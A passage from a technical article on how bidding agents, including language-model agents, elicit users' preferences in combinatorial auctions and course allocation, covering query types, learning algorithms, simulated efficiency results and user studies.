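The questions also differ in how hard they are to answer. A value query asks for a number, often for a bundle the user has never considered. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) calls value queries impractical in most real auctions for this reason and relies on demand queries instead. A demand query is more like ordinary shopping, but with 20 items the user must find the best of about a million bundles. Even with a calculator, students in Hakimov and Khanna's study sometimes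 missed the best of at most 27 university places. Lahaie and Parkes use an easier version, in which the user sees a bundle and a set of prices and either accepts the bundle or names any better one. Comparisons are probably easiest, since students in Budish and Kessler's study were better at ranking courses than at saying how much they preferred one to another.

Demand queries with a single price for each type of item can also fail to reveal what some bundles are worth. In the training example, one block of four nodes was worth 40 to the laboratory and two were worth 100. If every block costs the same, the laboratory wants both when the price is below 50 and neither when it is above 50. It never asks for one, so its answers would be the same if one block were worth nothing. Suppose a rival values one block at 80 and has no use for a second. The best allocation gives each bidder one block,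 for a total value of 120. An auctioneer who considers only bundles that somebody has requested would give both blocks to the laboratory, for a total of 100. One value query about a single block would fix this. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) prove in *Prices, Bids, Values* that in some auctions no number of such demand queries can raise efficiency much above 50%, even if bidders also report the true value of every bundle they requested.

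### Which valuations take few questions to learn

Computer scientists had studied a similar problem called query learning, in which a program works out an unknown function by asking about it. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, point out that a value query is what that field calls a membership query. But an auctioneer only has to find the best allocation. Suppose a collector will pay $100 for a complete set and at most $50 for anything less, and the only other bidder will pay at most $50 for anything. The auctioneer can give the collector the whole set without learning exactly what either bidder would pay for the other bundles.

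Finding the best allocation can take far fewer queries than learning a bidder's full preferences. Blum and colleagues describe bidders who value every bundle of at least a certain size at 1, except for one secret bundle of exactly that size, which is worth nothing. With 20 items, finding the secret bundle can take 167,960 value queries. But if two such bidders are competing, an auctioneer can find the best allocation with at most nine. It finds the first bidder's minimum size, then two different bundles of that size that the bidder values at 1. It then asks the second bidder about the items left over from one of them. If the second bidder values those at 1 too, both are satisfied. If not, the auctioneer can safely give the first bidder the other bundle and the second bidder the rest, without needing to identify either bidder's secret bundle.

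Valuations that are short to write down can still be hard to elicit. Blum and colleagues imagine a square grid of items, say 20 by 20. One bidder wants any full row and the other wants any full column. Every row crosses every column, so they can't both get what they want. But a coin toss for each item has also divided the grid into two secret parts, and the row bidder would be equally happy with one part and the column bidder with the other. Each valuation has only 21 entries, yet an auctioneer who knows everything except the coin tosses needs more than 500,000 value queries on average to find the division that satisfies both. With demand queries that use item prices, the average is still at least about 25,000, because the row bidder's secret part contains about 200 items and is hardly ever cheaper than the cheapest row of 20.

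Lahaie and Parkes avoid this problem by letting the auctioneer set a separate price for every bundle and every bidder. A single demand query can then test the auctioneer's whole estimate of a bidder's valuation, because the bidder will object if any bundle looks too cheap. Each of the grid's bidders would need to answer at most 22 demand queries and 8,400 value queries.

With this kind of demand query, the number of questions depends on how long the valuation is when written in a given format. The last column of the table is for 30 items.

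| Valuation | Questions that are always enough, for n items | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | n value queries | 30 |
| XOR list of t bundles | t + 1 demand and tn value queries | Five bundles: 6 and 150 |
| Item values with adjustments for groups, t terms in all | tn + 2 demand and (tn + 1)(t² + 3t)/2 value queries | Five terms: 152 and 3,020 |
| Any r of k particular items are worth 1, fewer are worth nothing, and r is known | 8r² + 5k + 14kr ln n + 1 demand queries | Any 3 of 10: about 1,550 |

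(Some demand queries lead to one or two more value queries, not counted here, to find which bundle the agent had wrong.)

The laboratory's valuation has five entries in both the XOR format and the adjustment format. If the market also sold 27 items that the laboratory didn't want, the agent would need at most 150 value queries in one format and 3,020 in the other. These are worst-case guarantees for particular algorithms, so an agent may need far fewer. But they show that the choice of format affects how many questions the agent asks as well as how long the bid is.

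Sometimes the agent doesn't need to learn the valuations. Suppose two bidders have XOR lists in which no bundle contains more than three items. The best allocation gives each bidder at most one listed bundle, so at most six items matter. A random division of the items has at least a 1 in 64 chance of giving all six to the right bidders. An auctioneer who asks both bidders to value 300 random divisions therefore has a better than 99% chance of finding the best allocation, however many items there are.

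The agent may not know in advance which pattern its user's values follow. Santi et al. (2004) prove in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* that if two classes of valuation can each be elicited with a polynomial number of value queries, so can their union. An agent that is unsure which of the two classes applies can therefore still elicit its user's values with a polynomial number of questions.

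### An auction that asks until everyone is content

Lahaie and Parkes turned their result into an auction. Huang and colleagues later gave each user in that auction an agent, called a learning proxy.

1. Each agent reports an XOR list of the bundles and values it has learned so far. The list starts empty.
2. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total reported value, and sets prices for every bundle and bidder that support it.
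3. Each agent shows its user the assigned bundle and the prices, and asks whether the user would prefer another bundle. If everyone is content, the auction ends.
4. A user who isn't content names a bundle they prefer. The agent asks what it is worth, then asks what it would be worth without each item in turn. If the value doesn't fall, the agent leaves that item out for good.
5. Every item in the bundle that remains is essential to its value. The agent adds this bundle to the list, and the auction returns to step 2.

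For example, if the laboratory named data and priority together, the agent would find that the pair is worth 10, priority alone is worth nothing, and data alone is still worth 10. So it would add data alone to the list, with a value of 10.

The table shows how the auction might go for the laboratory if the hospital (70 for C) and the archive (25 for P) have already reported their values. The auctioneer can set the laboratory's price for each bundle at its reported value minus a fixed surplus, but never below zero. From the second round, that surplus is 25, the amount the laboratory would keep under VCG payments.

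| Round | Assigned bundle | What the laboratory would prefer | Added to the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | The full set for 0 | Full set, 120 |
| 2 | Full set for 95 | CD for 0 | CD, 90 |
| 3 | Full set for 95 | CP for 0 | CP, 60 |
| 4 | Full set for 95 | C for 0 | C, 40 |
| 5 | Full set for 95 | Nothing else | |

A zero price means only that the auctioneer has no reported value for that bundle yet, and an agent would have to explain to its user that it is not a real offer. The bundle containing only data is still not on the list when the auction ends, because even at a price of zero it would give the laboratory a surplus of 10, less than the 25 it already has.

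Huang and colleagues use higher prices, equal to the reported values. At those prices, the laboratory would get no surplus from the full set, so it would still prefer to get data for free, and the auction would take a sixth round. In this case, the auction would end only once the agent had learned the whole valuation. Lahaie and Parkes conjecture that lower prices generally require bidders to reveal less.

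The agent asks at most n value queries for each listed bundle, plus one for the preferred bundle's own value if it doesn't already know it. It also asks one demand query for each listed bundle and a final one when the user is content. At n per bundle, the laboratory's five bundles allow up to 15 value queries, although there are only seven bundles to ask about. An agent that remembers the answers, and uses the fact that an extra item never lowers a bundle's value, needs only five in the auction above. The procedure avoids far more questions in larger markets. With 30 items and five essential bundles, the limit is 150 value queries, while there are more than a billion bundles. But the procedure is impractical for a large additive valuation, which needs an XOR entry for every bundle.

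Real users will also make mistakes. If the laboratory says that the full set is worth 120 and then that it would be worth 119 without an irrelevant item, the agent will keep the item. A sensible agent would ignore small differences. Ignoring differences of up to 2 can't reduce the bundle's stated value by more than 2 in total, because the agent compares every answer with the value of the original bundle.

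Huang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated bidders for six items, which can form 63 bundles. It needed around ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency, which is a lot for six items.

### Letting a model choose the next question

Unlike the learning proxy, machine-learning methods predict the values of bundles that the user hasn't mentioned, and use those predictions to choose the next question. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) describes the basic loop. Bidders first value some random bundles, and the auctioneer fits a model to each bidder's answers. The auctioneer then finds the allocation with the highest total predicted value, asks each bidder what their bundle in that allocation is worth, adds the answers to the data and repeats.

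This loop corrects overestimates well, because a bundle the model overvalues will tend to appear in the predicted allocation, and the auctioneer will then ask about it. But the auctioneer may never ask about a bundle the model undervalues. A later design called BOCA reduces this risk by using optimistic estimates, which favour bundles the model knows little about.

Most of the recent designs use monotone-value neural networks, whose structure guarantees that an extra item never lowers a bundle's value and that an empty bundle is worth nothing. A small one can represent the laboratory's valuation exactly:

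v = 40C + 10D + 40f(C + D − 1) + 20f(C + P − 1) + 10f(C + D + P − 2).

Each letter is 1 if the bundle contains the item and 0 if not, and f(z) is 0 if z is negative, 1 if z is greater than 1, and z otherwise. The multipliers are never negative, so adding an item can't reduce the total. The cap at 1 lets the network represent substitutes. For two blocks of eight nodes, A and B, 100f(A + B) is 100 whether the laboratory has one block or both. Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues prove that a network of this kind can represent any valuation in which extra items never lower a bundle's value.

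Their auction trains these networks using only demand queries. For each set of prices, the computer finds the bundle with the highest predicted surplus. If the bidder chose a different bundle, the training error is the difference in predicted surplus between the two. In the first table's demand query, a network that valued the full set at 110 would predict a surplus of 10 for the full set and 15 for CD. The laboratory chose the full set, so the error is 5, and training adjusts the network to remove it. If no amount of training brings the error to zero, no valuation fits all the answers, and the agent should ask the user about the contradiction.

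The auctioneer also uses the networks to choose the next prices. It raises the prices of items the networks predict will be in excess demand and lowers the prices of those they predict will be left over, until predicted demand roughly matches supply. It then asks the real bidders what they would buy at those prices. In an ordinary clock auction, which governments have used to sell spectrum, the auctioneer asks bidders after every small price rise, often about 5%.

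*Prices, Bids, Values* adds value queries. Its hybrid auction uses 40 demand queries, then up to 60 value queries about bundles in the predicted best allocation. The table shows what share of the highest possible total value each auction lost, on average, in four simulated spectrum markets with 100 queries per bidder.

| Simulated market | Ordinary clock auction | Machine-learning clock auction | BOCA (value queries only) | Hybrid |
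| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global synergies | 9.60% | 1.77% | Not reported | 0.00% |
| Local synergies | 17.44% | 8.36% | 0.39% | 0.04% |
| Single region | 0.37% | 0.41% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Multiple regions | 7.53% | 6.94% | 7.77% | 4.81% |

The hybrid does worst in the multi-region market, which is modelled on Canada's 2014 auction and is the most realistic of the four. Even there, it beats the other designs by at least about two percentage points. In every market, the hybrid beat the final results of both BOCA and the machine-learning clock auction within 74 queries. However, the simulated bidders never lied or made mistakes. The hybrid also needed at least 42 queries to overtake an earlier design, and few people would answer that many questions about bundles.

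Asking demand queries before value queries improves efficiency. At the start, the model has no information about which bundles interest the bidder, so a value query is likely to be about an irrelevant one. A demand query lets the bidder point to a relevant bundle, and value queries then supply exact numbers. When the researchers reversed the order, efficiency fell by up to five percentage points.

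Switching from one type of query to the other can also reduce efficiency. When a bidder picks a bundle priced at 50, the auctioneer knows only that it is worth at least 50, and records that figure. If the bundle is really worth 100, and a rival then answers a value query by saying that an overlapping bundle is worth 60, the auctioneer will give the items to the wrong bidder. The hybrid avoids this by starting its value queries with a "bridge bid", in which each bidder reports the value of the bundle they are currently due to win. Without the bridge bid, efficiency in the multi-region market fell by 7.3 points at the switch, and the auction needed 20 value queries to recover.

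An agent can also finish sooner, on average, by asking a question that is less likely to find the answer immediately. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) gives an example in which two bidders want one item. Their values are 2 and 1 with probability 25%, 4 and 3 with probability 35%, or 6 and 5 with probability 40%. The auctioneer is looking for a price between the two values. A price of 5 is the most likely to work immediately, with a 40% chance. But if it fails, neither bidder wants the item, and the auctioneer still can't tell which of the other two cases is true. It tries 3 and then 1, for an average of 1.85 rounds. A price of 3.5 works only 35% of the time, but if it fails, either both bidders want the item or neither does, which tells the auctioneer what price to set next. The average is 1.65 rounds. With 1,000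 possible cases instead of three, always trying the price most likely to work can take as many as 334 rounds on average, while choosing prices for what a failure would reveal takes at most 10.

Their program learned to make this choice by practising on whole auctions. In larger simulated auctions, though, an older method that looked only one step ahead needed fewer rounds in three of four markets. The new program's clear advantage was calculating prices 300 to 900 times faster. That speed matters less for an agent whose user takes minutes to answer.

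Machine Learning-powered Course Match applies the same approach to people choosing courses. Students start with the form that Budish and Kessler tested. The system trains a network on the form, asks the student to compare pairs of schedules, and updates the network with the answers. The training assumes that a student is more likely to pick the better schedule when the difference in value is large, so one careless answer doesn't override the rest. In simulations by Soumalias and colleagues, 20 comparisons increased the value of the schedule a student received by 14.2%. The simulated students made mistakes on the form about as often as Budish and Kessler's real students did. Every course had unlimited seats in this test, so the whole gain came from modeling each student's preferences more accurately.

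### When to stop asking

It is safest to stop when the answers prove the allocation is efficient, as they do in Lahaie and Parkes' auction once everyone is content. With item prices, such a proof may not exist. The machine-learning clock auction found market-clearing prices in 56% of the auctions with global synergies and 26% of those with local synergies. It found none in the multi-region market because none existed.

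An auctioneer can instead stop when little is left to gain. At any item prices, the highest possible total value is at most

(each bidder's best surplus at those prices, added together) + (the sum of the item prices).

This holds because a bundle is worth at most its price plus the bidder's best surplus, and the prices of all the bundles can't add up to more than the prices of all the items. Suppose C costs 60, D is free and P costs 20. The laboratory's best surplus is 40, the hospital's is 10 and the archive's is 5, so the limit is 55 + 80 = 135. If the current allocation gives C and D to the laboratory and P to the archive, for a total of 115, it can be at most 20 below the best, and is actually 5 below. At prices of 70, 0 and 25, the limit falls to 120. Giving the laboratory everything is worth 120, so it is the best allocation. Using this rule also takes some value queries, because a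 bidder's choice of bundle doesn't reveal how much surplus it brings.

An agent working for one user should also consider how much effort the next question requires. In the earlier example with one rival whose value was unknown, average regret was the square of the agent's error divided by 400. Suppose the agent knows only that the full set is worth between 70 and 150 to the laboratory, with every value equally likely. If it bids the midpoint, its expected regret is the square of the range's width divided by 4,800. Asking whether the set is worth more than the midpoint halves the range.

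| Range the agent has reached | Expected regret if it stops | Saved by one more question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 to 150 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 110 to 150 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 110 to 130 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Each question saves a quarter as much as the one before. If answering a question costs the laboratory 0.2 in staff time, the agent should ask only two. It should ask more when more is at stake. Canada's 2014 auction ran for 108 rounds over 22 business days, which was reasonable for licences worth billions of dollars but would be far too long for a week of computing time.

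This rule considers only the next question, so it can stop too early. Sometimes an answer saves nothing by itself but makes the following question much more useful, as the price of 3.5 did in the auction for one item. An agent should look at least two questions ahead when the stakes justify the extra calculation.

### What the answers give away

Answers can also reveal information that others can exploit. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (Hwang, 2026) studies platforms where large investors look for others to trade with privately. An investor's answer may reveal which shares it expects to rise or which risks it needs to hedge, and others can then trade against it. In simulations based on share prices from four countries, demand queries alone or value queries alone achieved only about half the possible gains from trade, while a combination achieved 88%.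 But the most efficient version asked about exact securities. When Hwang added a penalty for revealing information, asking about baskets described partly by their exposure to broad market risks worked better, even though the resulting trades were less valuable.

Questions can also reveal information about other bidders. If the auctioneer in a machine-learning auction asks the laboratory how much it would value data and priority without compute, the laboratory may guess that the auctioneer expects another bidder to win the compute.

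An agent can limit the leakage by keeping its user's answers private and passing on only what the market requires. For instance, the laboratory might tell its agent about the client's deadline and payment, while the agent reports only that the laboratory would buy eight nodes at today's price. This protection depends on who runs the agent. If the company selling the compute also provides the agent, the laboratory has good reason to ask where its answers are stored before giving any.

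## Using a language model to infer what was not asked

Most bundles will still have no stated value when the user stops answering, however well the agent chooses its questions. The learning proxy treats each of these as worth no more than the highest value the user stated for any bundle inside it. A language model can often make a better guess, because it has general knowledge of how people use the goods and can read whatever the user has written. Huang and colleagues used a model to estimate the missing values directly, while Soumalias and colleagues used one to answer comparison questions in the user's place.

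### Estimating the missing values

Huang and colleagues ran simulated auctions with six items and three bidders each. Each auction sold either Apple electronics, jams and chutneys, or bicycles and scooters. They compared the learning proxy with four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Agent | What the language model does | Exchanges with each user to reach 75% efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
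| Learning proxy | Nothing | About 10 |
| Question chooser | Picks the next value or demand query | About 10 |
| Estimator | Also estimates the value of every bundle the user hasn't priced | 4 |
| Estimator with an opening question | Also begins with one question in ordinary language | 2 |
| Hybrid | Does the same for ten rounds, then hands over to the learning proxy | 2 |

Letting the model choose the questions made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the estimates. The opening question then halved the number of exchanges. But a user can answer an open question with a whole paragraph, so counting it as one exchange probably understates the user's effort.

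These agents also lose the learning proxy's safeguard that the auction can't end until every user is content. The language model can report that its user is content without asking, so the auction may end by giving the user a bundle they would have rejected.

The agents cut every estimate by a quarter, partly to keep the user from overpaying. Huang and colleagues add that an inflated price can put a bundle out of the user's reach. The XOR format makes overestimates worse, because it treats a bundle as worth at least as much as anything in it. Suppose the laboratory's agent guesses that compute alone is worth 100, when it is worth 40, and the laboratory then says that compute and data together are worth 90. The pair's value in the bid is still 100, because the pair contains compute. If the agent cuts its estimate for compute to 75, the pair's value becomes 90, as the laboratory said. A cut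 of a quarter prevents overbidding only if the original estimate is no more than a third too high.

The hybrid phases out the estimates. After the tenth round it asks the learning proxy's questions, and in every round it multiplies the estimates by 0.95 but leaves the user's stated values unchanged. The estimates fall to less than half their original size after 14 rounds and less than a tenth after 45. In the example, the inflated figure for compute falls from 75 to below the true 40 after 13 rounds, after which a stated value of 40 would replace it.

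For most of the first 50 exchanges, the hybrid's values were closer to the user's than the learning proxy's were. But the learning proxy reached the exact valuation about ten rounds sooner, because the language model had used some questions poorly. Estimates are therefore most useful when the user stops early, as most users probably will.

The method doesn't scale as it stands, because the agent asks the model about every unpriced bundle. That requires up to 63 estimates for six items and more than a million for 20.

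A bigger concern is that the same model, GPT-4o mini, ran the agents and simulated all 27 bidders. It wrote a description of each bidder, then used the description to value all 63 bundles. An agent is likely to guess well when its user is the same model, since both will make similar assumptions about, say, how much a stylus is worth without a tablet. Huang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave values similar to GPT-4o mini's. But Gemini was given the full descriptions, which the agents never see, so this check doesn't show how well an agent would guess the values of a bidder unlike itself.

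### Answering comparisons for the user

Soumalias and colleagues need far fewer calls to the model. They start from Machine Learning-powered Course Match, but the simulated student writes one statement of preferences instead of comparing schedules. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the statement and answers about 300 comparisons, and these answers train the network that values the schedules.

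This raised the value of the student's schedule by 19.3% over the form alone, compared with 14.2% when the student answered 20 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 13% to 26%, so the statement seems about as good as the 20 comparisons but isn't clearly better. However, 26% of students ended up with a worse schedule than the form alone would have given them.

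The gain depended on how the model worked through each question. When it had to list each schedule's courses, complements and substitutes before choosing, it picked the better schedule 72% of the time. Without that step, it was right 60% of the time, and the gain fell to 3%, which could be due to chance.

The gain also depended on how much the student wrote:

| Student's statement | Comparisons answered correctly | Gain in schedule value |
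| --- | --- | --- |
| Three detailed paragraphs | 72.3% | 19.3% |
| About 180 words | 71.7% | 10.4% |
| About 80 words | 68.0% | 6.5% (could be chance) |

The detailed statements are much more thorough than most real ones would be. A language model wrote them from a list of the student's true values, with instructions to cover every group of complements and substitutes and "leave nothing out". Few of Budish and Kessler's students reported interactions between courses on the form. Real students might mention more interactions in free text, but nobody has shown that they would mention all of them.

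Some of the gain comes from correcting mistakes on the form. When the simulated students made about half as many mistakes, the gain fell to 4%, which could be due to chance. A laboratory that can already state its values accurately would gain less from such an agent.

Courses again had unlimited places, so each student got the schedule that the network ranked first. In a real market, other people's demand often rules out a user's favourite bundle, and the agent must choose well among the rest. The method may help with that choice too. For the top tenth of schedules, the average error fell from 51 points to 28, so the network had learned more than which schedule was best. But the experiment can't show how much the method would raise efficiency when people compete for the same goods.

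### Is it enough to be right more than half the time?

Soumalias and colleagues support their method with a proposition that if the language model answers more than 50% of comparisons correctly, the student's true valuation minimises the training loss, which measures how badly a valuation fits the model's answers. If this were true in general, an agent could make up for a mediocre model by asking it more questions.

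The argument rests on a theorem from Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*. Suppose the loss is symmetric, which means that the loss for one answer and the loss for the opposite answer always add up to the same constant, K. Let R be a valuation's average loss on the correct answers. If every answer has the same probability η of being wrong, the valuation's expected loss on the model's answers is

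(1 − η)R + η(K − R) = (1 − 2η)R + ηK.

When η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so the valuation with the lowest loss on the correct answers also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones.

The important condition is that every comparison must be equally likely to go wrong. Having only two possible answers does not guarantee this, although Soumalias and colleagues claim in their proof that it does. With two answers there is only one way to be wrong, but some comparisons can still be much harder than others. If the error rate η varies, each comparison counts in the total with a weight of 1 − 2η, using its own η. A comparison that the model gets wrong 80% of the time has a weight of −0.6, so training favours valuations that contradict the user on that comparison.

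Ghosh and colleagues have a second result for uneven error rates, but it has stricter conditions. The error rate must be below one half on every comparison, not just on average, and the best valuation must fit the correct answers with zero loss.

The proposition therefore may not apply when a model's errors are systematic. Suppose an agent asks its language model whether the laboratory would rather have compute and data for free or the full set for a price between 0 and 50, with all prices equally likely. Priority is worth an extra 30 to the laboratory, but the model always answers as if it were worth 20. Its answers are wrong only for prices between 20 and 30, so it is right 80% of the time. The table compares this model with one that makes random mistakes on 20% of questions, showing how many of each model's answers fit the true valuation and how many fit the wrong one.

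| Type of error | Answers that fit 120 for the full set (true) | Answers that fit 110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80% | 68% |
| Systematic | 80% | 100% |

Both models are 80% accurate, but asking more questions helps only with the model whose errors are random. In that case the true valuation fits the answers best, and more answers make that clearer. The systematic error makes the wrong valuation fit perfectly, so more answers add to the evidence for it.

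The loss function is another difficulty. If the network gives probability p to the recorded answer, the loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where the designer chooses q between 0 and 1. For two possible answers, the losses add up to

(2 − p^q − (1 − p)^q)/q.

The sum always equals 1 when q is 1. But Soumalias and colleagues used q = 0.3, for which the sum varies between 1.25 and 3.33, so the loss isn't symmetric and the theorem doesn't apply. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) introduced this loss in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. For q below 1, they proved only a bound on the damage from noise, and the bound gets looser as q falls. They used lower values because networks learn very slowly when q is 1. On one image-recognition test, a network trained with the symmetric loss reached 38% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with a standard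 loss reached 40% after seven.

Even with the symmetric loss and no mistakes, training on comparisons without prices can distort the scale of a valuation. If a valuation already puts every pair in the right order, doubling all its values raises the probability the network assigns to each correct answer, which lowers the loss.

The method can still work well without the proposition. The gain was 19.3% with this loss and 8.3% with a standard one. But the researchers' own tests show that accuracy just above 50% is not enough. They replaced the language model with a program that made independent random mistakes at a chosen rate:

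| Comparisons answered correctly | Change in schedule value |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

At 55% accuracy, students would have been better off with the form alone. The theorem describes the average loss over unlimited comparisons, but a few hundred answers that are barely better than a coin toss can easily override what the network learned from the form.

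The table also suggests that a real model's mistakes do more harm than random ones. Llama was right 72% of the time and produced a gain of 19.3%, while random mistakes at 70% accuracy produced a gain of 26.5%. The difference is only just larger than chance would explain, but it would be consistent with the model repeating the same kinds of mistake, as newer models have done in other experiments.

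### When the user's words leave the choice open

Suppose a user has ranked four datasets from first to fourth but hasn't valued any bundle. If the datasets don't affect each other's value, the first and third together must be better than the second and fourth, because the first is better than the second and the third is better than the fourth. The ranking doesn't settle whether the first and fourth are better than the second and third, so an agent that has only the ranking should recognise that it doesn't know.

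*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight model OSS-120B on questions like this. On almost every open comparison, all four models chose the bundle with the user's favourite item. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. They made this choice even when one bundle had a single item and the other had 20.

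The proposition can't handle this kind of systematic error. If a laboratory values its favourite dataset at 50 and 20 others at 10 each, and the values add up, the 20 are worth 200 together and the model picks the wrong bundle. If the others are worth 1 each, they total only 20 and the model is right. The ranking is the same in both cases, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help.

Models also made errors when the user had stated only some comparisons. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, then A ranks above C, but the stated preferences may not determine how an item outside that chain compares with these three. Claude and Gemini often gave an answer when no chain of stated preferences supported one, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often reported that a comparison was undecided when a chain settled it. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of possible answers helped Gemini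 identify undecided comparisons, but it also led Claude to pick that option when the answer followed from the user's statements. An agent therefore can't rely entirely on a model to flag when its answer is a guess.

A model can also fill in unstated preferences from its other habits. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 simulated shopping choices. Ratings, prices and nudges affected the models' choices more than people's, often three to ten times as much. In one condition, 13 of the 17 significantly preferred cheaper products, and a lower price raised the chance of a purchase by 15 to 34 percentage points. An agent with such a habit might save its user money on an unimportant purchase. But if the user never said how much quality mattered, it might also choose a cheap dataset that is useless for the job.

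### Written instructions or past choices

The auction and course experiments simulated their users, so they can't show how well real people describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, such as a certain payment and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing, and could look back at their choices as they wrote.

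The researchers then set up two agents for each person, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 choices and the other received the written instructions. Each agent predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Each person's bonus was determined by a lottery that they or one of their agents had chosen, so people had good reason to take the tasks seriously.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
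| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 of the person's choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically solid but small, at about 0.4 of a question out of 13. Compared with knowing nothing, instructions added six percentage points and choices added nine. Two informative choices did as well as a whole set of instructions, whether they were hard choices or came from a group designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk. Two easy choices, such as those where one lottery was plainly better, did slightly worse than the instructions.

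The problem was mostly in the instructions people wrote. Claude's own instructions, written from the same choices, were significantly better than people's and about as good as the choices themselves. They were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239. People referred more often to the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, and Claude to "expected value". A standard economic formula with one number for each person's attitude to risk predicted 75%, a statistical tie with the agent that saw the choices, so Claude was not unusually good at learning from choices.

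The average hides large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46%, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked each person which agent they wanted to make choices for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% picked it, which is not distinguishable from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. A market that lets users decide how to brief their agents therefore can't assume they will choose the more accurate way.

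An agent can have both kinds of information, but then it has to decide what to do when they conflict. In Ellis and Huang's data, the two predictions differed in about a quarter of cases. Given both sources, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. A user who switches from Claude to GPT-5.4 may therefore find that the same instructions carry less weight.

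### What lottery choices can show about bundles

Choices between lotteries are a favourable test for learning from a few examples, because the probabilities and prizes are on the screen and one number per person explains much of the behaviour. Each choice therefore gives some information about how that person values every other lottery. Bundles can be harder, since a choice between two of them may not help predict the value of a bundle with different items. For example, knowing that someone prefers compute with data to compute with priority doesn't tell us what a second dataset is worth to them.

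Written instructions may also compare better with past choices when users are valuing bundles. Suppose 20 items are for sale. If a user writes that everything else is useless without compute, the agent can set the value of all 524,287 bundles without compute to zero. The agent learns only one inequality from a choice between two bundles, although it can infer more if it knows the pattern of the user's values. So we can't conclude from Ellis and Huang's result that bidding agents should rely on past choices instead of instructions.

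Some of their evidence points the other way. People whose choices departed more often from the standard theory of risk were harder to predict, and predictions from their instructions suffered more than predictions from their choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. If so, users may find bundles harder to describe than lotteries. Ellis and Huang leave choices with more dimensions to future work, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

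Lottery choices do help with one part of bidding for bundles, deciding how much risk to take. Suppose the laboratory can buy compute for 60 now and might be able to buy the dataset for 10 later. It gains 20 if it gets both and loses 20 if it gets only the compute. The agent can't infer from the laboratory's value for each bundle what chance of getting the dataset would justify buying the compute, but it might be able to infer this from the laboratory's choices between lotteries.

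In the experiment, people left out things that affected their choices and couldn't easily tell which agent understood them better. Both problems probably carry over to combinatorial markets, because neither depends on the choices being about lotteries.

### Asking a better question first

An agent can ask users about preferences they leave out. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to do this for film recommendations. They took complete profiles of people's tastes, removed the facts one at a time from most specific to most general, and trained the model to ask for the next missing fact. The trained model starts with an empty profile and asks about genre and period before directors and special effects.

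The researchers compared the true profile with the one the model had built after up to ten questions. The trained model scored 0.68 and the untrained one 0.40 on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. Including the questions in the record along with the answers made the trained model less likely to repeat itself.

Starting with general questions makes sense for bundles too, as the laboratory's deadline showed. But the score weights every fact in a profile equally, while an agent in an auction mainly needs facts about bundles that might win. The simulated users also answered from a fixed profile and said they had no preference when the profile didn't cover a question. Real people may make up an answer to be helpful, and the agent would then treat it as a firm preference.

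Anthropic's Project Deal shows what can go wrong when an interview leaves out a relevant question. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for them without checking back, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run that counted. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste well but hadn't asked what he had at home, and a second snowboard is worth much less to him than the first. The laboratory's agent would make the same mistake if it bought compute without asking about the laboratory's old machines.

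### Real users and newer models

The experiments on bundles used simulated people, and real people took part only in experiments that didn't involve bidding for bundles.

| Study | Users | Models behind the agents | What the agents worked on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | 27 simulated bidders | GPT-4o mini | Bundles of up to six items |
| Soumalias and colleagues | Simulated students | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B, also ChatGPT | Schedules of five courses |
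| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | Simulated film viewers | Gemma 7B | Profiles of film tastes |
| Ellis and Huang | 267 people | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 | Pairs of lotteries |
| Anthropic | 69 people | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Second-hand goods, traded one deal at a time |

The models in the first three rows are several generations old. There appears to be no public rerun of the auction or course experiment with human users or current models. Huang and colleagues name human bidders as a next step. Soumalias and colleagues tried OpenAI's o1, which answered more than 80% of comparisons correctly, but they stopped the test because of the cost. Their results with random mistakes suggest that this accuracy should produce a gain larger than 19.3%, provided the remaining mistakes aren't all of one kind.

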